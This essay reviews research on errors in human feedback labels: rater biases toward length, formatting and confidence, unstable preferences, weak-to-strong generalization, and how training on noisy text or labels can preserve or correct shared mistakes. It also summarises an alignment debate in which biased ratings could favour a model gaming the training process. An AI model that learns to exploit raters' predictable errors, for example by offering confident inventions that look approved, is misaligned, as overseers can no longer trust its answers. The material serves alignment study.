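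A rater who can't judge a dose of methotrexate still has to pick an answer, and will pick it on grounds she can judge, such as clarity or tone. Raters probably often choose wrong answers this way, because those answers come from a language model trained to write what people approve of.

GPQA also suggests that finding a correction is hard even when people can search the whole web. GPT-4 scored 39% on the test's hardest subset when it came out, and later models have done much better. Some of that improvement must come from better reasoning, but the improvement is also consistent with the idea that a model can have knowledge its raters lack.

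### Length, formatting and confidence

Raters who can't check an answer's substance can still see how long it is, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with the user. Wen and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, flattering or long. The researchers who ran those studies had to decide in advance which features to test.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) learned the features from the data. They took pairs of answers from seven feedback datasets and converted each answer into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the difference between two answers using a few features out of a possible 32, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance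 of being preferred, holding length constant because its effect on preferences is already well known and would otherwise be mixed with the effects of the other features.

| Where the judgments came from | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, where the public votes on anonymous models | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
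| HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM, conversations about values and controversies | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment, also about values | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |

Movva and colleagues found that people in all of these groups tended to favour direct answers and structured formatting, but other preferences reverse from one group to the next. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena and less likely on HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured answers that stressed harms and took a critical stance, while people in Community Alignment marked them down, so the liking for agreeable answers is not universal either. A preference can therefore be shared across one group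 of raters and absent in another, and a developer could find it by comparing the two.

The numbers in the table describe preferences, not error rates. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, and a preference for headings is not in itself an error. A preference causes an error only when it outweighs something more important, for example when a rater prefers a confident invention to an honest "I don't know". The dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF could cause such errors, but the data do not show how often it did.

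The rating form can also bias all raters in the same direction. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators decided whether tweets contained hate speech and offensive language, as two separate questions. They found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. The two figures can't both be right, and with more annotators, each would only become more precise.

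### Ratings without a stable preference

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many survey respondents gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF data often have the same problem, especially when the ratings concern values.

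Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced one day and evasive another. They selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

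They also looked at *PluriHarms*, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Only three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person rated two versions of a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

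According to the abstract of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix supports a smaller figure. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five people from the more consistent half of the annotators and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels from the whole pool. The verdict changed on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Panels from the less consistent half changed the verdict on 11 prompts, or 7.3%. The published figure may well be the sum of the two, which is 28 prompts or 18.7%, though it could also come from a smaller set of prompts. Some verdicts would probably change with any new selection of annotators, so even 11% may overstate the effect of inconsistency.

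The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. If less consistent raters lean towards leniency, averaging does not cancel their errors, and some of what looks like individual noise is shared across the pool.

However, their measure of inconsistency may partly explain this. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. A careful rater who finds one prompt about self-harm dangerous and another harmless would look inconsistent, and her average rating would be lower than that of someone who marks everything on the subject as harmful. Repeating identical prompts, as in PRISM, would separate careful raters from erratic ones.

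### When disagreement is not a mistake

Raters may disagree because they want different things, in which case neither is making an error. Li and colleagues found that people's education and experience of toxic content help explain how they disagree about harm, whereas random slips would be unrelated to either. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to bullet points, while most of the others strongly prefer bullet points. A majority vote would override that minority's preference without correcting an error.

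Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, tried to separate mistakes from differences of this sort in HH-RLHF. They first scored the answers with eight highly ranked reward models. In about 26% of the comparisons, at least five of the eight preferred the answer that the human rater had rejected. Three new annotators then judged a sample of 160 comparisons and explained their choices. They could also say that both answers were good or both were bad, which the original raters could not. From the explanations, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliable labels:

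| Source | All eight models and most new annotators reject the label | New annotators call both answers bad | New annotators disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The question is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

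When the new annotators disagreed with each other, the reason was a difference in taste, criteria or thresholds in 94% of cases, and almost never a plain mistake. Plain mistakes were common where the reward models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label. In one example, a user planning a date asked for ideas other than board games, and the original rater chose the answer that suggested board games. This error is idiosyncratic, because nearly anyone else would have caught it.

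The sample is small, and the reward models date from 2024. The method can also miss shared errors, because the reward models had learned from preference data. If the original rater, the models and the new annotators all preferred the same wrong answer, the method would have counted the label as reliable.

Raters who agree about which of two responses is worse can still draw the line between harmful and safe in different places, which can make their agreement look worse than it is. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four raters put categories of harm in almost exactly the same order, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. When raters labeled each of the models' responses harmful or safe, the average kappa was only 0.31.

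The objection holds for cases like these. The formula that assigns each answer a single deserved score, $T_i$, does not fit a choice between paragraphs and bullet points, and averaging the votes hides that people differ. But a difference in values doesn't explain why someone would score the same greeting at 10 and then at 100, or why some raters approve the methotrexate answer. Those raters want the patient to live, and they would change their verdict if they read the package leaflet. A label is a mistake in this sense if the rater would take it back after learning the relevant facts.

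Judgments of harm often combine facts and values. Most raters don't know enough physics to judge whether a change in boron levels could damage a reactor, and many may give the same wrong answer. Well-informed people can still disagree about how much risk a chatbot should accept to help a nuclear engineering student.

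## What a model trained on faulty labels learns

A reward model is trained on raters' choices but not their reasons, so a misclick and a sincere mistake about methotrexate look the same in its data. It still doesn't reproduce every wrong label, because fitting thousands of labels with one set of weights makes it average over similar items, which removes some errors. A reward read from a model's internal representations is worth building mainly if it removes errors that this averaging leaves behind.

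### The top answer and the sampled answer

Suppose raters label handwritten digits, and on a random 20% of the images of a 1 they enter 7. A network trained on these labels gives every digit a probability, and its penalty on each image is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's label. If a share $q$ of the labels say 7 and the network gives 7 a probability of $p$, the average penalty is

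$$-(1-q)\ln(1-p) - q\ln p$$

This is smallest when $p = q$. The network therefore learns the proportions of the labels, 80% for 1 and 20% for 7.

How much the wrong labels reduce accuracy depends on how the network's answer is chosen from those probabilities. Choosing the most probable digit gives 1 for all of these images, which is correct even though a fifth of the labels were wrong. Drawing a digit at random according to the probabilities gives 7 a fifth of the time. If raters enter 7 on 45% of the images, the most probable digit is still always right, but at 55% it is always wrong.

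The network's top answer works like a majority vote. Even if each image has only one label, the network pools the labels of images that look alike. Reward models pool comparisons in the same way, and they give the more popular answer the higher score whether 55% or 95% of raters prefer it. Reinforcement learning pushes towards the higher score, so its effect is more like choosing the top answer than sampling one.

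A network can tolerate a lot of noise on these terms. Zack M. Davis cites experiments by Rolnick and colleagues (2017) in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI alignment. In those experiments, networks still learned to read digits with twenty noisy labels for every reliable one, as long as the correct label stayed slightly more common than any single wrong one. It helps that a random label is correct a tenth of the time. With 10 reliable labels and 200 random ones, a digit gets about 30 correct labels and 20 for each of the nine wrong digits. Only 14% of the labels are correct, but the correct one is still the most common. (Davis had first written "twenty wrong labels", which ten digits don't allow. If the correct label is the most common, the wrong ones can't outnumber it by as much as nine to one.)

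None of this helps when the most common label is wrong. A talk by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), opens with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. If it rolls around the outside, the correct answer is 4, because its centre travels around a circle of radius 4. The tempting answer is 3, because the large circumference is three times the small one. If most raters answer 3, a model trained on their labels will learn to output 3, and more labels will only increase its confidence. Qiu and colleagues also ask the audience what a random person in the room would answer, which gives them information that the labels lack, much as the surprisingly popular rule does.

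### A small model as the rater

Identifying which errors a model learns from its labels requires knowing the right answers, which are often unavailable with human raters. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) therefore used a small language model in place of the rater. They trained this small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the ceiling, which is how well the large model does without the supervisor's errors.

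Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In an experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time. The student was a linear probe on the internal representations of a newer network that had learned from images without labels. The probe reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own with correct labels, a PGR of 0.415.

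On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 had a median PGR of about 0.25 with the smallest supervisor, and the largest students often exceeded 0.5. PGR was usually only about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2, when students predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF. The "correct" labels for this task were human preferences, so a mistake that most raters made would have counted as correct. PGR here measures how well a student overcomes a small model's errors, but not whether it overcomes errors that people share.

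Burns and colleagues found clear signs that students were learning their supervisors' mistakes. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they repeated some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on language tasks and 0.05 on preferences, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

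With unlimited data, ordinary training should teach the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. The students did better partly because they had limited data and trained briefly. Larger students also repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the mistakes of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit.

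Adding a term called the confidence loss to the training rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction even when the supervisor's label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On some tasks it had little effect or made results worse, for example where the student was not much larger than the supervisor. The method favors what the student learned in pretraining over the label, which is also the idea behind an internal-representation reward, so both would presumably fail where the pretraining text is wrong. For example, if a model trained on text from 1981 was confident that stress causes ulcers, the confidence loss would make it more confident.

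### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues suspected that a student gains less when its supervisor's mistakes are easy to imitate, so in Appendix E of their paper they varied the kind of error while holding the number of errors fixed.

The first experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions. A mid-sized model turned each question into a long list of numbers. The supervisors were linear probes that used only the first $k$ numbers, and the students were probes that could use more of them. A student could therefore imitate its supervisor perfectly by copying the supervisor's weights and setting the rest to zero. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct answers and then labelled another 13,000. Students trained on those labels hardly improved on their supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right.

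Next, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisors. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels. Nothing in a question predicts whether its label was flipped, so the errors had no pattern for the students to learn.

They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor was before the flips. It had removed the noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes. In the notation for raters' scores, training removes $e_{ij}$ and, with enough raters, $c_{ij}$, leaving $T_i + b_i$, the pool's average opinion of the answer.

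Another experiment on several language datasets compared the small model's real mistakes with five artificial kinds of mistake, all at the same error rate. The labels came from models and deliberate flips, so the right-hand column gives only a loose human equivalent.

| Labels that the researchers flipped | Comparable mistake by raters |
|---|---|
| Random ones | Misclicks |
| Those on the longest prompts | Hurried raters misjudge long answers |
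| Those on the shortest prompts | Raters give short answers too little thought |
| Those the ceiling model was least sure about | Raters fail on questions that are hard for the model too |
| Those the ceiling model was most confidently right about | Raters reject a fact that the model knows well |

PGR varied widely between these sets of labels. Students trained on random flips often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on the small model's real mistakes often improved first and then started to learn the errors. Students learned the errors on long prompts much faster, presumably because length is easy to detect. The last row is closest to the methotrexate case, though the raters' mistake in that case also follows its own pattern, since they approve whatever a layperson would find plausible.

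In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every prompt, choosing "correct" or "incorrect" to match the weak supervisor's label. A student could then fit its training data by copying that one word. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 (uncertainty 0.108), although the students still made real gains on several tasks.

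Reward models aren't normally given the rater's verdict as input. But a model that could predict the verdict from the answer alone would be in much the same position as one that was given it. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be much better at imitating people than their own models were at imitating small models, and they name this as one of the main differences between their experiments and the problem they want to solve.

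### When a student corrects its teacher

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student model will be more accurate than its labels if, roughly, it cannot fit the wrong labels without also getting some correctly labelled items wrong.

Their example is a crude rule for sorting documents by sentiment, which labels any text containing "incredible" as positive and any text containing "horrible" as negative. Suppose ten film reviews make the same complaint, eight with the words "it's horrible that anyone paid to see this" and two with "incredible" in place of "horrible". The rule labels the eight correctly and the two incorrectly. A student model that looks only at individual words can fit all ten labels, so it learns both mistakes. A student that recognises the reviews as paraphrases and gives them all the same label can't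 fit all ten. Answering "negative" contradicts two of the rule's labels and answering "positive" contradicts eight, so the student learns "negative" and corrects the rule's mistakes.

The formal version rests on two properties. A student is robust on an item if it gives the same answer to that item's neighbours, such as its paraphrases. The data must also satisfy an expansion condition, which says that correctly labelled items have enough wrongly labelled neighbours. For any large enough set $U$ of correctly labelled items (of the kind that some possible student gets right),

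$$P(\text{neighbours of } U \mid \text{wrongly labelled}) > c \cdot P(U \mid \text{correctly labelled})$$

For example, if $c$ is 0.9, any such $U$ that contains 80% of the correctly labelled items must have more than 72% of the wrongly labelled items among its neighbours.

Let $\alpha$ be the error rate of the labels among items with the same true answer, which must be below one half, and let $d$ be the share of those items on which the student disagrees with the labels. For a student that is robust everywhere, and provided $d$ is not too large, the theorem of Lang and colleagues reduces to

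$$\text{student's error rate} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

If the labels are wrong on 20% of items, the student disagrees with 20% of the labels, and $c$ is 0.9, then the student's error rate is at most 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35), or 13%. As $c$ approaches zero, the bound rises to at least $\alpha$, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. If the student isn't robust everywhere, the bound has an additional term.

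This account explains much of Appendix E. Random flips leave every wrongly labelled item surrounded by similar items with correct labels. Flipping the labels of all the longest prompts leaves far fewer such neighbours, at least for a student that groups prompts by length. The account's prediction for the methotrexate answer is less clear. If the student's neighbourhoods contain only paraphrases, raters approve every version of the daily dose, and no neighbour has the correct label. But a pretrained student might also represent the daily dose as similar to other dangerous overdoses, including some that laypeople recognise and reject. The labels on those overdoses would then push the student towards the right answer. This depends on whether the student groups doses by how dangerous they are or by how plausible they sound to a layperson.

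Lang and colleagues also report that elaborate methods for combining several crude rules into one label rarely do much better than a majority vote once a classifier has been trained on the resulting labels. Training may already do part of the averaging that these methods attempt.

### The argument over point 20

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue between Simplicia, an optimist, and Doomimir, a pessimist with views close to Yudkowsky's. Simplicia finds it plausible that biased ratings would favour gaming the training process over behaving well. But she asks why, if networks can learn digits from mostly wrong labels, biased raters should cause disaster and not just a small loss of performance. The dialogue ends without a direct answer. In the comments, John Wentworth answered with Yudkowsky's point 20, that raters make predictable errors and a faithful learner learns them,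 and went on to argue Doomimir's side.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that Rolnick and colleagues had found good generalisation even when the wrong labels favoured easily confused classes. Turner also pointed to the weak-to-strong results, in which larger students kept improving with the same supervisor. If learning the supervisor's errors were a severe problem, one might expect the more capable learner to learn them better. (Turner later clarified that labelling mistakes can certainly cause harm, and that the claim was only that point 20 does not describe an obvious lethality.)

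Wentworth replied that the correct label in the digit experiments was never less common than a wrong one. When the two became equally common, accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to about 50%. Point 20 is about cases where most raters choose the wrong label, so a network that reports the most common label would be wrong too. Turner objected that "wrong a large part of the time" is a compact description of an error, so accuracy should have fallen well before the tie. Wentworth thought the slow decline was exactly what one would expect from a network that learns the proportions of the labels and reports the most common one.

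Turner then noted that accuracy had fallen too fast for that explanation, since the top answer should stay right until the tie. Another commenter suggested that the networks had too little data to ignore the noise, which seems the most likely explanation. Even a majority vote of 101 independent labels, each right 55% of the time, is right only about 84% of the time. A network with a limited number of labels for each kind of image has a similar problem near a tie.

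Another commenter illustrated what "predictable" means here with a deck in which every card should read 0, but a third have been changed to 1. If the changed cards are in random positions, the best strategy is to predict 0 every time, which is correct for the whole original deck. If every third card is changed, a learner will predict 0, 0, 1 and be wrong on a third of the original deck. The error rate is equally easy to describe in both cases, but a learner can predict which cards are wrong only in the second. Labels that are wrong at random, even with a bias towards certain digits, are like the cards changed at random. The digit experiments are therefore weak evidence for or against point 20, and Wentworth also thought they had little relevance to it.

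Wentworth estimated from the graphs in the weak-to-strong paper that a typical supervisor was right on 60% of the language items. The student agreed with about 90% of the supervisor's correct labels and 70% of its incorrect ones. By these figures, the student was wrong on 34% of all items, made up of 28% where the supervisor was also wrong and 6% where the supervisor was right. Wentworth attributed the 28% to the student learning the supervisor's errors and called this the main obstacle to better performance.

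As another commenter pointed out, this attributes too much of the error to the faulty labels. The two models are similar and some questions are hard for both, so a student trained on perfect labels would also get some of those items wrong. That student's accuracy is the ceiling. If it were 90%, for example, 10 of the 34 percentage points of error would remain with perfect labels, and the faulty labels would account for the other 24. PGR would then be (66 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.2, which is about what Burns and colleagues report for ordinary training with their smallest supervisors. The exact split depends on the real ceiling, but Wentworth's conclusion still holds unless that ceiling is much lower.

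Turner is right that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors, and this is the best evidence on the optimistic side. But it may not extend to human raters, because in Appendix E the methods that worked well on a small model's natural mistakes failed almost completely when the mistakes were easy to imitate. One commenter called this the strongest reason to doubt that the main results are relevant. Another expected that well-timed stopping would usually keep performance from getting worse as students grow, but that performance would level off because training has to stop so early. The evidence supports Wentworth on what a model learns from predictable errors, but it doesn't show whether the result would be lethal, which is what Turner disputed.

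Wentworth praised the weak-to-strong experiments for checking student models against something better than the labels they were trained on. An earlier study of RLHF for summaries, which Davis had cited in the thread, used human ratings for both training and final evaluation, so it couldn't detect mistakes that the raters made both times.

### Human raters and newer models

The evidence on raters suggests that many human mistakes are easy to predict, like the labels on long prompts and unlike random flips. In the study by Wen and colleagues, for example, raters relied on a few simple tests to judge a program. When raters value headings and bold text more than accuracy, a reward model can pick up that pattern about as easily as it can pick up the length of a prompt.

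Fatigue, misclicks and changes of mood are at the other extreme. A reward model trained on enough comparisons should largely ignore them already, so a developer who wants only to remove these has little reason to read rewards from internal representations. (With few comparisons per kind of answer, the noise does matter, and a probe that needs fewer labels could help.)

Newer language models make fewer mistakes when they stand in for raters, but they tend to make the same ones. Take two judges like the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, each right 92% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors. They are both wrong on

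$$0.08^2 + 0.56 \times 0.08 \times 0.92 \approx 4.8\%$$

of the items. When one of them is wrong, the other is therefore wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Some of these shared "errors" may really be mistakes in the gold labels, which good judges would all appear to get wrong together.

If one frontier model trained on another's labels, it would already agree with most of the wrong ones. The confidence loss can't correct those, because it works by favouring the student's own judgment over the label. The large gains in the 2023 experiments came from pairing a capable student with a supervisor whose mistakes it could recognise, and much of that advantage is lost when both are frontier models.

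## How training on text combines conflicting claims

Millions of people wrote the text in a pretraining corpus, far more than any company could hire as raters. Whether their mistakes average out and leave the truth depends on what training averages over and on how often the people who are wrong give the same wrong answer.

### Separate averages for separate contexts

A network that predicts the next word learns how often each word follows a given context, much as a classifier learns the proportions of its labels. The context includes the topic, the style and any sign of who is writing. After "Package leaflet: methotrexate tablets. Take your dose once a", the likely next word is "week". In a forum post by someone describing their pills from memory, "day" might be more likely. Training favors keeping these predictions separate, because a single prediction for both contexts would be less accurate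 in each.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 leaflets, all of which give the weekly dose, and 900 forum posts, of which 30% do. A single vote over all the passages would go 63% to 37% for the daily dose. A model that has learned the two contexts separately gives the weekly dose a probability of 100% in a leaflet and 30% in a forum post. For a question that could belong to either, it mixes them:

$$P(\text{weekly}) = g \times 1 + (1-g) \times 0.3$$

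Here $g$ is the weight that the wording of the question gives to leaflets. The weekly dose ranks first if $g$ is above 2/7, or about 29%. So a model can answer correctly even when most of the corpus is wrong, and it can answer incorrectly when a question is phrased like a forum post, even if most of the corpus is right.

A model trained on two conflicting claims keeps both if nothing in the context distinguishes them. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes four small language models after training on pairs of contradictory facts. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models split theirs just as evenly. Across different wordings of the question, GPT-2 XL produced both answers for 48% of the facts, and the others did so for more than 65%.

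### Chess models that outplay their teachers

To resolve a disagreement, a model must also choose an answer. As with the handwritten digits, it can sample from its probabilities or give the most probable answer, and a setting called temperature moves it between the two. The software usually raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model samples words in the learned proportions, while near 0 it almost always gives the most probable word.

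In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to show how this affects mistakes. They trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, on text records of online games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks played at a level of about 1500, better than any player in their training data.

They also proved that a model can't do this at a temperature of 1 if every player is equally likely to have supplied each move. Its expected score in any position is then the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best of them. The improvement comes entirely from favouring the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote.

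Imagine a position in which 40% of players find the best move and 60% blunder:

| Temperature | Chance of the best move if the blunders are spread evenly over three moves | Chance of the best move if all the blunders are the same move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

Lowering the temperature removes blunders that vary from player to player but makes a shared blunder nearly certain. In the real games, the benefit was concentrated in a few positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, a low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That fits how weak players often lose, by playing sensibly until one serious blunder, with different players blundering in different places.

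The third network's rating never rose above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 in this way. They found that moves varied less in the stronger group's games, as this explanation predicts. But stronger players would choose more similar moves anyway because they find good moves more often, so the measurement doesn't show that their remaining mistakes are shared.

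### When authors know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the chess effect "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outdo its sources. They tested all three with simulated authors who write about connected facts concerning fictional people and places.

In the denoising experiment, each simulated author got as few as 20% of the facts right. A GPT-2 model trained on the writing of 100 such authors answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 it was only about as accurate as a single author. As with the randomly labelled digits, the simulation drew each mistake independently, so no single wrong answer could become common among the authors.

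Skill selection relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a pharmacist is right on 95% of questions about doses and 50% about football, and a football fan is right on 40% and 90%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that samples from the mixture is right 84% of the time on doses and 82% on football. That average of 83% beats both the pharmacist (72.5%) and the fan (65%), even at a temperature of 1. If the two wrote equal amounts about everything, the model would average 69% and do worse than the pharmacist. For two authors $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

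$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\right] > 0$$

where $r$ is how well an author does on question $x$ and $g$ is the share of the text about $x$ that the author wrote. On the whole, the better-informed author must also be the more prolific one.

They present selection as the remedy when non-experts share a misconception. The simulation seems to have drawn each author's mistakes separately here too, so it doesn't really test that case. If the non-experts all give the same wrong answer, the experts have to write more than half of the text on the topic for their answer to be the most common, compared with only about 9% if the non-experts' answers spread evenly over ten wrong ones.

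The weekly dose of methotrexate probably meets even the stricter condition, because pharmacists and doctors write a lot about the drug and most other people never mention it. Specialists presumably also wrote most of the detailed text about ulcers in 1981, but hardly any of them suspected a bacterium, so giving specialists more weight would not have helped.

The last route, skill generalization, combines facts that no single author has put together. A Llama model with one billion parameters was trained on single facts from authors who each knew one area, along with 80,000 example questions that link two facts from the same area. It was then tested on questions that link facts from two different areas. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names occur together. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

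Of the three routes, only this one could correct a mistake made by every author, since the right answer need not appear anywhere in the text. But it still has to start from correct facts, and in this experiment no author wrote anything false. Current models are much larger than a billion-parameter model from 2024 and reason at length before answering, so they can presumably go much further by this route.

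### Random errors and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random errors with coherent ones by training small networks from scratch on mathematics problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. In one problem, $3(2x+5) - 4x$ simplifies to $2x + 15$. A random error changes one step arbitrarily and might give $2x + 11$. A coherent error applies the same false rule to every problem of a type. For example, the rule of multiplying only the first term in the brackets gives $2x + 5$.

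Measuring which solution a model favours is harder than it looks. Suppose random errors take ten equally common forms. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. Compared with any one wrong answer, the correct one wins every time and holds 50/55 of the probability, or 91%, although the model has no preference for the truth at all. Krestnikov therefore counts all the wrong answers that the error generator can produce:

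$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_j P(\text{wrong answer } j)}$$

On this measure, a model that matches the frequencies in its training text scores 50%, no matter how many forms the errors take. Only a score above 50% suggests that training favours the correct answer.

With 86 million parameters, the correct answer held 59.0% of the probability against random errors. The same models looked far more truthful when the comparison used only one wrong answer, with a share of 77.6% and a win in 87.4% of pairs. Against a coherent false rule, the share was about 49%. (It fell slightly short of 50% because the right and wrong solutions differed in length.)

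Larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave similar results:

| What determined the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| One false rule | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| One digit in the problem | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| Two or three digits (two smallest models only) | 47.6% to 49.2% |
| All the numbers in the problem, by a formula that no model learned | 53.2% to 56.1% |

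In the third row, the wrong answer is the correct one plus one of ten fixed amounts, chosen by the last digit of one number in the problem. A model can learn this pattern and predict each mistake. The more digits the choice depends on, the harder the pattern is to learn, and the more often the model answers correctly. The errors in the last row are as deterministic as those in the others, but the models couldn't predict them, so the errors behaved like random ones.

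Although the correct answer's share was only 43%, the models with 474 million parameters still favoured it over the wrong answer that the digit selects, by about 65 to 35. The selected answer therefore had roughly 24% of the total, and the other wrong answers together had about a third. The correct answer's low share could reflect less confidence in the arithmetic or a shift towards the false system, and Krestnikov says that the saved results aren't enough to tell which.

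Models favor a consistent error more often when it is more common. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models gave its answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, they did so in 90%. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. Random errors have less effect, even when they are a large majority. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct answer still had 36% of the probability, compared with about 8% for the average wrong answer. If the models had matched the frequencies of the solutions, the correct answer would have had only 20%.

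The latest version, from November 2026, no longer claims to have shown the idea behind the word "compression" in the title. The first version, from March, argued that training favours whichever system of answers is easier to compress, so the correct answer should do better as the false system becomes more complicated. Increasing the number of false rules from one to ten made the correct answer win more pairs, but its share of the probability fell from 48% to 39%. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that coherent errors do worse than chance and that models of every size favour correct answers over random errors. On one of the two main sets of problems, no model below 86 million parameters favoured correct answers over random errors.

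In a separate experiment, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 55.6% of the probability to the correct answer over a single false rule. Models therefore don't always prefer an error that is consistent, though this result still lacks an explanation.

This is also the work of one author, on synthetic mathematics, with models far smaller than those in commercial use. Some of the larger models had only two training runs per condition. The result for coherent errors carried over to Wikipedia articles in which Krestnikov had consistently swapped one name for another. Small models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs. Krestnikov had no fair measure for random swaps. Still, the broad pattern agrees with the evidence from the chess models and simulated authors. The layperson's assumption about methotrexate, that people take tablets every day, is much more like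 a false rule than a random slip.

### How a model can tell sources apart

Unlike real text, the mathematics problems carried no sign of who had written each solution. A model that could use such signs to identify reliable authors would not have to weight every author equally.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models handle conflicting claims by learning "personas", groups of authors whose writing has features in common. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Wikipedia both write formally and agree on many facts. A model that places a passage in this group can then predict that the passage's other claims are also true.

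They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Human judges rated 32% of the answers from Alpaca, an early chatbot, as truthful. Further training on true answers raised this share to 58%, and training on false answers lowered it to 7%. The test questions were factually unrelated to the training questions, so the model had not simply learned the answers. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from practice at answering questions.

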